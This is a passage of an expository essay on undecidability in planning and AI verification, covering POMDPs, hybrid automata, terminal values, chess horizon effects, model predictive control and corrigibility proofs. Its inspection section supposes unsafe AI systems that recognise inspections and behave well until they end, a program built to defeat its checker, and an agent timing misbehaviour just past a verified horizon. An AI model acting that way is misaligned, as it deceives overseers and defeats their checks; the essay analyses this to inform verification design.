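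The best policy with limited memory may be much worse than the best policy overall, and solving the restricted problem does not show by how much. For instance, a planner needs 81 memory states to repeat a fixed sequence of one "check" and eighty "sims". A larger memory may do better, but no algorithm can find a large enough memory, or a distant enough deadline, for every problem.

### Years and steps

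The bound V_N + B/N is stated in terms of decisions, which so far have come once a year. With daily decisions, a 70-year horizon has about 25,600 steps. A limit on calendar time does not by itself limit the number of steps, because infinitely many fit into a finite period if each takes half as long as the one before.

Computer scientists study this problem with *hybrid automata*, which combine continuous change with sudden jumps. For example, a room's temperature rises at one rate when the heating is on and changes at another when it is off, and a thermostat switches the heating on or off when the temperature reaches a set level. Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011), in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time*, ask whether such a system can reach a goal within T units of time. Their models have no probabilities or hidden state, so any undecidability has a different cause from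 that in POMDPs.

| Type of hybrid automaton | Reaching the goal at any time | Reaching it within time T |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, where conditions may compare two variables | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Rectangular, where conditions compare each variable only with constants | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Rectangular, with no negative rates of change | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Initialised rectangular, where a variable resets whenever its rate changes | Decidable | Decidable |

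A time limit makes the difference only in the third row. To see why, suppose a jump requires some variable to equal exactly 1 and then resets it to 0. If the variable can rise at a rate of at most 3, it needs at least a third of a unit of time to reach 1 again. Two such variables therefore allow at most 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 of these jumps in ten units of time. Jumps without such an exact condition can occur any number of times, but Brihaye and colleagues prove that a course of events with a limited number of them leads to the same result. An algorithm then has only finitely many sequences of jumps to consider.

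This argument no longer works if variables can both rise and fall. Brihaye and colleagues show that an automaton with such variables can simulate a two-counter machine within a fixed amount of time, however many steps the machine takes. An algorithm that could decide whether the automaton reaches its goal by the deadline would therefore solve the halting problem.

A problem that a time limit makes decidable can still be very hard. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) shows that the case in the third row is NEXPTIME-complete. For some timed systems, a time limit does not make the problem decidable. *On The Reachability Problem for Recursive Hybrid Automata* (2014) considers automata that can call themselves, as a program can call a subroutine. With five or more clocks, whether such an automaton can reach a goal within a time limit is still undecidable.

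One solution is to limit both the duration and the number of decisions. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) defines its problem with one limit on the duration of continuous change and another on the number of jumps. For the planner in the dangerous period, a minimum interval between decisions would turn a limit on time into a limit on the number of decisions. If the planner makes at most one decision a second, it makes at most about 300 million in ten years and about 30 billion over the 1,000-year horizon from Markov's inequality.

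## What if planning stops at a date and the rest is estimated?

A horizon of a thousand years, or even seventy, is too long for most detailed plans. The usual remedy is to plan for a shorter time and give each state at the cut-off a terminal value, which estimates the value of everything afterwards. Blee-Goldman objected that this only moves the difficulty into the terminal value. In the example with Fast, Careful and Stall, we can calculate how much depends on the terminal value.

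Suppose the planner must keep to one action for a decade. Let v be the planner's estimate of the chance of eventual safety if the world is still in danger after the decade. An action's score is the probability that it leads to safety within the decade, plus v times the probability that the world is still in danger after it.

| Action | Score | v = 0.80 | v = 0.96 | v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
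| Fast | 0.8034 + 0.1074v | **88.9%** | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Careful | 0.3852 + 0.5987v | 86.4% | **96.0%** | 97.8% |
| Stall | 0.9900v | 79.2% | 95.0% | **98.0%** |

Fast and Careful have the same score when v = (0.8034 − 0.3852)/(0.5987 − 0.1074), or about 0.851. Careful and Stall have the same score when v = 0.3852/(0.9900 − 0.5987), or about 0.984. Fast is therefore best when v is below 0.851, Careful when v is between 0.851 and 0.984, and Stall when v is above 0.984.

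If the planner follows Careful after year ten, the correct terminal value v is 0.96. Careful then scores 0.3852 + 0.5987 × 0.96 = 0.96, the same as without a cut-off. A correct terminal value always has this effect, but finding it here required first solving the problem without a cut-off, which the cut-off was supposed to avoid.

The correct v also depends on what later decision-makers will do. If they choose Fast, v is 0.90 and Careful is still the best choice for the first decade. If they stall forever, v is 0 and Fast is best, because any success has to come within ten years.

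### Real deadlines and convenient ones

The difference between a real deadline and a convenient place to stop calculating also matters in *reinforcement learning*, where a program called an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Training usually consists of many short runs, each ending after a set number of steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when the learning algorithm handles that limit incorrectly.

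If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one test, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from an exit. Waiting moves it forward one place half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. A driver who always overtakes reaches the exit with probability (8/9)⁹, or about 35%, while one who always waits is certain to get there but needs 18 steps on average. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Agents without that information learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

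If the time limit is used only for training, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received by continuing. Using one estimated value to improve another is called *bootstrapping*. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate for the previous state towards r + γv(s′). If the task itself has ended, it uses r alone.

The difference was easy to see in a simulated hopping robot. In runs of 300 steps, an agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance, though it would have fallen over if the run had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". An agent trained on runs of only 200 steps, but with bootstrapping at the time limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

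In a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, each move lost the agent a point and each run lasted at most three steps. An agent that knew the time left went to the nearest goal it could reach, and stayed where it was if it could reach neither. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50 points from anywhere on the grid. The standard agent, which didn't know the time left and didn't bootstrap at the limit, learned to head for the nearest goal even when it was too far away to reach in time. That policy was wrong both for the task that ends after three steps and for the one that continues.

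Many programmers made this mistake because Gym, a popular software library now continued as Gymnasium, used to send the same signal, "done", whenever a run ended, whatever the reason. It now sends "terminated" if the task has ended and "truncated" if something outside the task, such as a training limit, has interrupted it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four tutorials in a 2022 Google search for a common learning algorithm handled the difference correctly. The developers rejected a version of the change that would have let old programs keep running, because users of those programs would never have noticed the error. A time limit that belongs to the task counts as termination, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* adds that the agent must then be able to observe the time remaining.

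Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable estimates, and suggest starting training runs from many different states to give the agent enough experience. Nobody can do this for the dangerous period, so a planner has to estimate v without seeing how worlds still in danger at year ten turn out.

### Errors in both directions

Blee-Goldman predicted a preference for early, visible stability and called it *truncation bias*. To test this prediction, suppose the planner can also choose "lock in", which immediately produces a stable but poor world, worth 0.85 on a scale from 0 (catastrophe) to 1 (safety).

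With the correct v of 0.96, Careful scores 0.96 and the planner should not lock in. If v is below about 0.434, the planner locks in because even Fast, the best alternative, scores less than 0.85. Between 0.434 and 0.851, the planner chooses Fast, accepting more risk to finish earlier. Truncation bias therefore occurs when the terminal value of continued danger is set too low. When that value is above 0.984, the planner stalls instead, so not every rule of thumb for setting v produces the bias. A planner might also stabilise too early by overrating a world that only looks safe, but whether anyone can recognise a safe world is a separate question.

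Mistakenly stalling for one decade does less harm than mistakenly choosing Fast for one decade. A decade of Stall followed by Careful leads to safety 95.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a decade of Fast followed by Careful. But a planner who still believes in the high v at year ten will stall for another decade, and then another. If the planner switches to Careful after a century of stalling, the total probability of reaching safety is only 86.9%, which is worse than choosing Fast throughout.

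Chess programs have made both errors. Most search a limited number of moves ahead and then give each resulting position a score, which serves as its terminal value. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) gave the name *horizon effect* to the mistakes caused by combining a cut-off with such scores. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), describes two forms of it.

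In the *negative horizon effect*, a program delays a loss it cannot avoid. In one of Berliner's examples, a white bishop is about to be trapped. A program that looks three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, finds that it can sacrifice a pawn first. Black's reply uses up a move, so the loss of the bishop falls outside the search and the program scores the position as if the bishop were safe. On its next turn, the program finds the threat again and looks for something else to sacrifice. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six turns in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

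The *positive horizon effect* leads a program to take a gain too early. In another example, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Pushing it immediately forces Black to give up a knight for it. If White first made two quiet bishop moves to prepare the pawn's advance, Black could not make that trade, but a three-move search is too short to find this benefit. The program takes the knight and has a much harder win. This error resembles truncation bias, because the program undervalues what it could gain by waiting.

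Programmers had tried extending the search by two moves along the program's preferred line. Berliner pointed out that this reveals a threat one move away but not one further off, so moving the horizon was not enough. He proposed keeping a description of every danger found during the search and checking for those dangers when scoring the final positions. The score would then reflect a trapped bishop even if its capture lay beyond the horizon.

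More recent programs have failed to finish won games because their scores do not distinguish a fast win from a slow one. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that predicts the scores of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, and plays without searching ahead. Its largest version reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people. In training, every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. The network therefore sometimes switches between winning plans without completing any, and it can draw or lose because small chances of a mistake add up. To prevent this, the developers let Stockfish choose the move when the network predicted a winning chance above 99% for each of its top five moves and Stockfish confirmed this. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in another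 system, which gives checkmate in one move and checkmate in twenty the same score.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

Blee-Goldman's claim that the cut-off moves the undecidable problem is correct for POMDPs in general. If an algorithm could always estimate the terminal value to within 0.01 for every possible belief about the state at the cut-off, backward induction from those estimates would also give the best chance of success to within 0.01. Condon and Lipton's result shows that no algorithm can always do this.

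A particular decision may need much less accuracy. An error in v changes the difference between two actions' scores by the size of the error times the difference between their chances of still being in danger at the cut-off. For Fast and Careful, an error of 0.1 in v changes the comparison by 0.1 × (0.5987 − 0.1074), or about five percentage points. The error matters less if the cut-off is so late that the period has almost certainly ended under every policy.

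Sometimes the planner can show that v lies in a range where the best action is always the same. In the example, choosing Fast every year would succeed 90% of the time, so the best v is at least 0.90. Sixteen rounds of value iteration from above show that it is at most 0.9841. Careful is the best action for the decade throughout this range, so the planner can choose it without calculating the exact value, 0.96.

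When the state is hidden, any policy whose success rate the planner can calculate still gives a lower bound. An upper bound is harder to find. The planner could calculate the best chance of success for someone who sees the state from year ten onwards, but this bound may be far too high. For the expanding automaton with x = 1/2, it is 1 when the true value is 1/2.

### Replanning with a moving horizon

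So far the planner has committed to one action for ten years. *Model predictive control*, which engineers use to run machines and industrial processes, replans at every step. *Robust contraction-based model predictive control for nonlinear systems* (2025) describes the method as solving a finite-horizon problem from the current state each time. The controller carries out the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again, moving the horizon one step later.

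Replanning can correct the distortion caused by a deadline. With v = 0 and a fixed thirty-year deadline, the planner switches from Careful to Fast in year 13. With a moving thirty-year horizon, thirty years always remain, so the planner chooses Careful every year and reaches safety 96% of the time. But if the horizon is too short, the planner repeats the same mistake every year. A planner who always looks ten years ahead always chooses Fast when v = 0, and stalls every year until a catastrophe happens when v = 1.

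Replanning once a year makes the ten-year horizon less sensitive to v. If the plan can also use different actions in different years, Careful is the best first move for any v between 0.751 and 0.988, a wider range than when the plan had to use one action for all ten years. With a moving horizon of 22 years, Careful is the best first move for every v from 0 to 1. This result depends on the small risk in Stall, as it did with a fixed deadline.

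Engineers also design the end of the plan to prevent such failures. A *terminal cost* serves as the terminal value, and a *terminal constraint* allows only plans that end in a region where the controller has a known way to keep the system stable. According to *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026), an ideal terminal cost bounds the cost of continuing forever as tightly as possible. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) derives the terminal cost and constraint from a given policy. In the example, a planner who knows how to carry out Fast could set v = 0.90. Careful then scores 92.4%, which the planner can achieve by choosing Careful for ten years and Fast afterwards.

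Terminal constraints are often hard to design. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, replace them with extra steps at the end of the plan and multiply the cost of those steps by a weight λ. They assume that near the target, replanning with just these extra steps reduces their total cost by at least a fraction α of the cost of the step taken. If α is 1/4, a weight of 4 makes the weighted cost fall by at least the full cost of that step. The extra steps then replace a terminal cost that engineers would otherwise have to design by hand.

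The second argument is about why the constraint is unnecessary. Let β be the highest cost of the extra steps from any state in the region around the target, and d a minimum cost for each step outside it. Perez and colleagues show that if the best plan's N ordinary steps end outside the region, the plan has never entered it. Those steps then cost at least Nd, and the extra steps, weighted by λ, cost more than λβ. So if the best plan costs no more than Nd + λβ, its ordinary steps must end inside the region. A larger λ extends this guarantee to more starting states, including any from which the system can get close enough to the target within N steps.

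The guarantee applies to systems in which the controller can see the current state, and that state and the chosen action determine the next one. The dangerous period in the example is different because how it ends depends on chance. No action is certain to reach safety within ten years, so a planner who required that certainty would find no acceptable plan.

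## Can anyone tell that the goal has been reached?

In the example with Fast, Careful and Stall, the planner always knows whether the world is safe, ruined or still in danger. A real planner may not know this, and so may be unable to follow a rule such as "continue until the world is safe".

In the simplest case, the ending is obvious when it happens, as when the team finds the hiker. Patek's theory of hidden-state problems assumes that the planner always sees that the process has ended, even though it may be unsure of the state along the way. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) makes the same assumption in its experiments, so they can stop each run as soon as it reaches a final state.

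The planner would probably notice a catastrophe, but might not be able to tell lasting safety from a dangerous year in which no catastrophe happened. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is over, and a 50% chance that it continues with the 0.2% annual risk of catastrophe that Careful carries. Ten years without a catastrophe raise the probability that the danger is over to only 50.5%, and a century without one raises it to 55%.

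### Evidence from inspections

Testing can provide stronger evidence than waiting. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe. A safe system passes every yearly inspection, and an unsafe one passes each inspection with probability 0.8. An unsafe system then passes n inspections in a row with probability 0.8^n, so after n passes the probability that the system is safe is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n) = 1/(1 + 0.8^n).

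After ten passed inspections, the probability that the system is safe is 90.3%, and it takes 21 to exceed 99%. These figures assume that every unsafe system has an independent 20% chance of failing each year's inspection. But some unsafe systems might recognise an inspection and behave well until it is over. The table shows the probability that the system is safe if none, a tenth or all of the unsafe systems can do this.

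| Inspections passed | None can fool the inspectors | One in ten can | All can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.3% | 83.6% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.1% | 90.2% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 90.9% | 50% |

If one unsafe system in ten can fool every inspection, the probability that the system is safe never rises above 90.9%. A planner who has promised to continue until the system is 99% likely to be safe will continue forever, even if the system is safe. A planner who wrongly believes that no system can fool the inspectors will stop after 21 passes, with a 9.8% chance that the system is unsafe instead of the 0.9% they calculated.

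### Declaring the end

Inspections never give certainty, so someone has to decide when the evidence is good enough. *Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination* (Hansen, 2007) made that decision part of the model. *Achieving Goals in Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato and Zilberstein, 2009) describes a process that ends when the decision-maker takes a terminal action, whose reward can depend on the hidden state, while every other action has a negative reward. In the problem with the tiger behind one of two doors, opening a door is a terminal action.

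The decision-maker can always recognise a declared ending, because they cause it. But declaring a system safe does not make it safe, and the reward for the declaration depends on whether it is true.

To see how long the planner should wait, suppose each year of inspections costs 1 and declaring an unsafe system safe costs L. If the system fails an inspection, the planner scraps it at no further cost. Another inspection is worth its cost if the chance that it exposes an unsafe system, multiplied by L, is greater than 1. If no system can fool the inspectors, the planner should therefore continue as long as

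0.2 × (probability that the system is unsafe) × L > 1.

Here the planner needs to look only one inspection ahead, because each pass makes the next inspection less likely to find anything. If L is 100, the planner should declare the system safe after 14 passes. If L is 1,000, it should wait for 24, and if L is 10,000, for 35. Each tenfold increase in L, the loss from a mistaken declaration, adds only about ten years.

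If one unsafe system in ten can fool every inspection, then with L = 1,000 the planner should stop inspecting after 23 passes, one fewer than before, even though there is still a 9.5% chance that the system is unsafe. Further inspections of the same kind would almost never reveal the remaining danger. The planner has to find a different kind of test, accept the risk, or give up the system.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) point out that a POMDP makes no distinction between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. Stopping to ask questions delays a robot's arrival, and moving on may reveal that it is in a dead end. Likewise, a planner deciding whether to inspect for another year should account for what might happen to the rest of the world during that year.

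Amato and Zilberstein use the cost of waiting to limit how far ahead a planner has to look. Suppose every step before the declaration costs at least c, declaring now has an expected reward of R_now, and the best possible reward for a declaration is R_max. Waiting can gain at most R_max − R_now, so the best plan waits at most (R_max − R_now)/c steps on average. With L = 1,000, an immediate declaration has an expected cost of 500 and a correct one has a cost of zero, so the best plan waits at most 500 years on average. This limit is loose, but it makes the search for a plan finite.

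When several decision-makers share a goal, Amato and Zilberstein require all of them to take a terminal action at the same step. They don't use a visible goal state because everyone might be able to recognise the goal yet lack the information needed to help the group reach it. They leave open whether an algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan for a group under assumptions as weak as Patek's.

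Getting several parties to agree that the end has come can also take a lot of communication. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies rational agents with unlimited computing power who start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity are close. Two agents estimating one quantity need a number of messages at most proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task, ε is the allowed difference between their estimates, and δ is the allowed chance of failing to agree. D can be enormous even for a task with a short description. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's AAAI 2026 summary of this and a related paper, reports that the worst-case amount of communication also grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number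 of agents.

These results concern the resources needed to reach agreement, not whether an algorithm can reach it. Two parties can also agree that a system is safe and both be wrong.

### Rice's theorem

Blee-Goldman's objection to watching for the goal rests on Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. "Never prints the letter X" is such a property, but "has fewer than a thousand lines" is not, because two programs of different lengths can do the same thing. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

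The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose the property is "harmless", a program that runs forever without doing anything is harmless, and some program D is harmful. To find out whether an arbitrary program M halts, we can write a new program that first runs M in private and then, if M halts, does whatever D does. The new program is harmful if M halts and harmless if it doesn't, because then it never does anything. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program is harmless would therefore also solve the halting problem. For a property that the do-nothing program lacks, the same argument works with a program D that has it.

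*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also describes a program built to defeat a particular checker. The program contains a copy of the checker and runs that copy on its own code. It misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned", so the checker is wrong either way. This resembles Blee-Goldman's picture of a misaligned AI searching for gaps in the procedure people use to verify it.

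To cause the problem in the last column of the table, though, a real AI only has to pass the inspections that people actually carry out, not defeat every possible checker.

### Can language models run any program?

Rice's theorem applies to programs in a general-purpose programming language, so Blee-Goldman also has to show that AI systems can carry out arbitrary computations. He cites two results. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B can exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The method uses specially designed prompts and an external memory, and doesn't change the model. Schuurmans notes that without external memory, any deterministic language model that reads text of limited length is equivalent to a machine with finitely many states,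 all of which an algorithm can in principle check.

Blee-Goldman cites the other result as "Feng 2024", and his description matches *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024). That paper proves that there is a finite Transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. It does not prove that every model in use can do this.

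*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that external memory is unnecessary when a model generates text step by step and uses its earlier output as input. It calls Schuurmans's earlier result weaker because that result needed separate software to pass information between the model and its memory.

So Blee-Goldman has good reason to treat an AI agent with unlimited memory as a universal computer. But this implies that the agent cannot be harmless for every prompt, because a universal computer can produce any output that a program can, including any harmful one. We can see this without solving the undecidable problem, which is to sort all possible prompts into those that lead to harm and those that do not.

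### All programs and one program

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but leaves open whether people can prove that a particular system is safe. A program that ignores its input and prints "0" is easy to verify, and engineers can prove useful properties of much more complicated programs if they design them for that purpose. Melo and colleagues stress that the theorem concerns *arbitrary* AI systems. They argue that developers should start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. They connect this approach to Tegmark and Omohundro's work on provably safe systems.

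*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026) uses the same body of theory, from Gödel and Turing, to argue more broadly that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But as with undecidable planning problems, the impossibility applies to the class as a whole, and people may still be able to predict a given system, even one powerful enough to run any program.

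Blee-Goldman's argument also concerns certainty, which a planner does not need. The planner with the yearly inspections never decides, in the sense of Rice's theorem, whether the system is safe, but can still have good reason to act. That reason depends on how likely an unsafe system is to pass, and Rice's theorem does not give that probability.

### Checking a limited run

A time limit makes verification decidable in principle, just as it does for planning. *Corrigibility* is the property that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that, without a time limit, no algorithm can correctly determine for every agent and environment whether the agent has any chance of ever violating this property. The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves if the program halts. In his summary of the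 work, Nayebi calls this a simple argument that other researchers may already have known.

He also shows that a similar question remains undecidable when the systems can consult the results of an oversight method, such as a debate between AI systems. Even if the method could answer some questions about halting, it could not answer others about programs that use the method.

If the question is only whether the agent will misbehave within H steps, a computer could go through every possible course of events. Nayebi claims that a randomised check can run much faster, in polynomial time. He assumes that H is at most polynomial in the size of the problem's description, and the verifier must be able to simulate the agent and its environment and recognise a violation when it happens. The verifier runs the simulation many times, with added noise to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated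 frequency of violations is below 1/4.

But his definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent that violates corrigibility in one run in ten would almost always pass the test.

A stricter cut-off is unlikely to make the claim true. Suppose the environment fills in a large Sudoku puzzle at random, and the agent misbehaves if, and only if, the result is a correct solution. The probability of misbehaviour is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for whether that probability is zero would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, and most experts believe no such algorithm exists. Simulations can only show that misbehaviour is rare. For example, three million runs without misbehaviour give 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one run in a million.

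Nayebi recommends repeating short checks instead of trying to verify an agent once. An agent that intends to misbehave just after step H would pass a check of the first H steps. Overseers can still catch it in time if they check each new stretch in simulation before letting the agent continue, provided that it behaves the same way there as in reality. Small risks would still add up. If each stretch has a 0.1% chance of a violation that the check misses, the chance of at least one missed violation over a thousand stretches is 63%. Repeated checks can make it safer to continue through a dangerous period, but passing a check for the next H steps does not show that the period is over.

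### Designing a system that people can verify

The same paper by Nayebi proposes an agent that is corrigible by design. Most training methods combine everything people want into a single score, but Nayebi's agent has five separate objectives. In order of priority, they are to wait for human approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task well. The agent weights the higher objectives so heavily that a gain on a lower one cannot make up for a failure on a higher one.

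Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that such an agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step during T rounds. The limit is proportional to the combined error in what the agent has learned and how it plans, but it is also proportional to

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this sum is about 17 for ten rounds and about 339,000 for a hundred. For long periods, the guarantee therefore means something only if the errors are extremely small. It also requires a limit on the learning error across all possible histories, and someone would have to establish that limit.

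One reader of Nayebi's summary objected that an agent with strict priorities might never consider its lower objectives, because any action could slightly affect the expected value of the top one. Nayebi replied that his four safety objectives concern only the current step, so the agent does not have to predict their distant consequences. The reader accepted this for the mathematical model, but thought it would be hard to build a real AI that focused so narrowly on the current step.

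### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose a different design rule, that every AI system should be certain to halt. An ordinary neural network already meets this rule, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the input has L bits, a verifier could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and check every output. Verification is therefore decidable but infeasible in practice, since even a text of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, which allows around 10^301 possible inputs.

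Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a "judge" program to check each output as it appears and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless one. The combined system then produces only outputs that the judge accepts, however the network works inside. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. In a dangerous period, the judge would have to tell whether an output will eventually cause harm, which may be as hard as recognising a safe world.

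Running the network in a loop can remove the guarantee that the computation ends. A language model may keep generating text without producing the marker that ends its answer, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that forces the whole system into a final state or a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any possible reward. The counter ends the run whatever the system's objective, but the penalty only makes stopping score higher, so it works only if the system really pursues the objective its designers gave it.

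Their claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable needs a further condition. Suppose a program reads a number n, runs another program for n steps, and misbehaves if that other program halts in that time. The first program halts for every n, but whether it ever misbehaves depends on whether the other program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in every case. The claim holds if there is also a known limit on the length of the input, as in their example of an ordinary neural network, or a known limit on the number of steps that covers every input.

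Even then, verification may take far too long. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2^80 possibilities as a tractable limit, but a computer checking a billion a second would need 38 million years. They also state that halting only lets a verifier check alignment in principle and does not make a system aligned.

A forced halt gives each run of the machine a fixed horizon. The dangerous period may continue past the halt, because people can restart the machine or build another, and the effects of its earlier actions remain.

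## Do the impossibility results show that plans cannot be ranked?

Blee-Goldman's essay is mainly about comparing interventions. Longtermists often claim that one intervention, such as research on AI safety, has a higher expected value than another, such as distributing malaria nets, once its effects on the far future count. He accepts expected value as a private rule of thumb but objects when people use it as a public justification, as if everyone ought to choose the option with the higher calculated value. In his view, such a claim needs a method that could establish the ranking, and no general method exists.

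He models the world as a POMDP with known probabilities and a discount factor γ below 1. An intervention usually settles only the first step, since people who have distributed nets can still do many things afterwards. He therefore treats each intervention as a restriction on the available policies. Its value is the highest expected discounted total that any remaining policy can achieve. "A is better than B" then means the best policy starting with A beats the best policy starting with B.

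### The choice between Enter and Safe

Blee-Goldman shows that such comparisons are undecidable by reducing the threshold problem to one. Given any POMDP and any number r, the threshold problem is to decide whether V*, the value of the best policy, is greater than r. He adds a new starting state with two actions. "Enter" gives no reward and starts the original problem one step later. "Safe" also gives no reward at first, but leads to an absorbing state that gives a reward of r(1 − γ) at every step forever.

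Entering delays every reward by one step, so it is worth γV*. Safe is worth

γ[r(1 − γ) + γr(1 − γ) + γ²r(1 − γ) + …] = γr.

Enter is therefore better exactly when V* is greater than r. For example, with γ = 0.99 and r = 70, the safe state gives a reward of 0.7 per step, and Safe is worth 69.3. If V* is 72, Enter is worth 71.28 and is the better choice. An algorithm that could rank every pair of interventions would also solve every threshold problem, which no algorithm can do.

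This reduction is correct. It needs the threshold theorem for discounted totals, and Blee-Goldman states the theorem mainly for undiscounted ones, but Madani and colleagues proved both versions in 2003.

### How much discounting changes

The reduction says nothing about how far apart the two values are. If every reward is between 0 and R, everything after the first N steps is worth at most

γ^N R + γ^(N+1) R + … = γ^N R/(1 − γ).

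Backward induction gives the best value over N steps. If each step's reward is between 0 and R and is discounted by a factor of γ per step, the best value with no time limit can be higher by at most γ^N R/(1 − γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is between 0 and 100, and 917 steps are enough to find the best value to within 0.01.

To rank two interventions, the planner can calculate both values over more and more steps until the lower bound for one exceeds the upper bound for the other. If the true values differ by more than 0.02, this happens within 917 steps. A smaller difference may take more steps, but the calculation runs forever only if the values are exactly equal.

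The ranking problem is undecidable because no algorithm can recognise every tie. If one could, the planner could run it alongside this calculation, and one of the two would always give an answer. With discounting, then, the theorem only rules out recognising every tie. A planner who has found no difference as large as 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 100 has little reason to care which option is better.

The 2003 result on approximation covers only objectives without discounting, but Boutilier and colleagues wrote that finding even near-optimal solutions to discounted problems is undecidable. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) states that an algorithm can approximate discounted values to any precision, although the exact threshold problem is undecidable. The paper studies models in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities at every step from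 a known range. So an adversary does not rule out approximation if the planner knows what the adversary can do, although Blee-Goldman lists adversaries among the features that make planning harder.

Without discounting, the reduction fails as written because the safe state gives a reward of r(1 − 1) = 0 at every step, so Safe has no value. Letting Safe give a reward of r once and nothing afterwards fixes this. The repaired reduction can also prove more than the original. If Safe succeeds half the time and Enter starts one of Condon and Lipton's problems, no algorithm can always tell whether Enter is much better or much worse than Safe.

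With a hidden state, the results are as follows:

| What the planner maximises | Exact ranking | Ranking if the values differ by at least a known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | Decidable | Decidable |
| Discounted total | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Total without discounting or a deadline | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Long-run average per step | Undecidable | Undecidable |

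It is not obvious which row applies to longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the best-known defence of the view that Blee-Goldman criticises, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) add up welfare without discounting later welfare. But a constant risk that everything ends has the same effect as a discount. They cite an estimate that natural causes of extinction alone would leave humanity an expected future of at least 87,000 years. If that meant an unavoidable risk of 1 in 87,000 every year, planning for about 400,000 years would be enough to get within 1% of the maximum total. Settling space might remove this risk, but even an interstellar civilisation might last only until stars stop forming, which Greaves and MacAskill put at about ten trillion years from now. If that were a firm limit, and people could make only so many decisions a year, the problem would be decidable but enormous.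 For longtermists who accept such a limit, results about computation time are more relevant than the impossibility results.

### The certification gap

In practice, people compare interventions using heuristics, which find good plans but don't guarantee that they are the best. Suppose a heuristic finds a plan worth 60 that starts with A and a plan worth 55 that starts with B. Blee-Goldman points out that this result only describes what the heuristic found. If it missed a plan worth 80 that starts with B, then B is better. He calls the difference between a heuristic's result and the true optimum the *certification gap*. He argues that without a limit on this gap, the ranking assumes, without verification, that the plans the heuristic misses affect both interventions equally.

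The danger is real, but comparing A with B requires less than he demands. If the plan worth 60 exists, A is worth at least 60, even if the heuristic missed better plans. Only B needs an upper bound. If someone can show that no plan starting with B is worth more than 58, A is better, regardless of the size of A's certification gap.

Blee-Goldman relies on *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) to argue that a guarantee is out of reach. One of the paper's theorems concerns planners with a fixed number of steps who can remember everything they have seen. For these planners, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the best value to within any fixed percentage below 100%.

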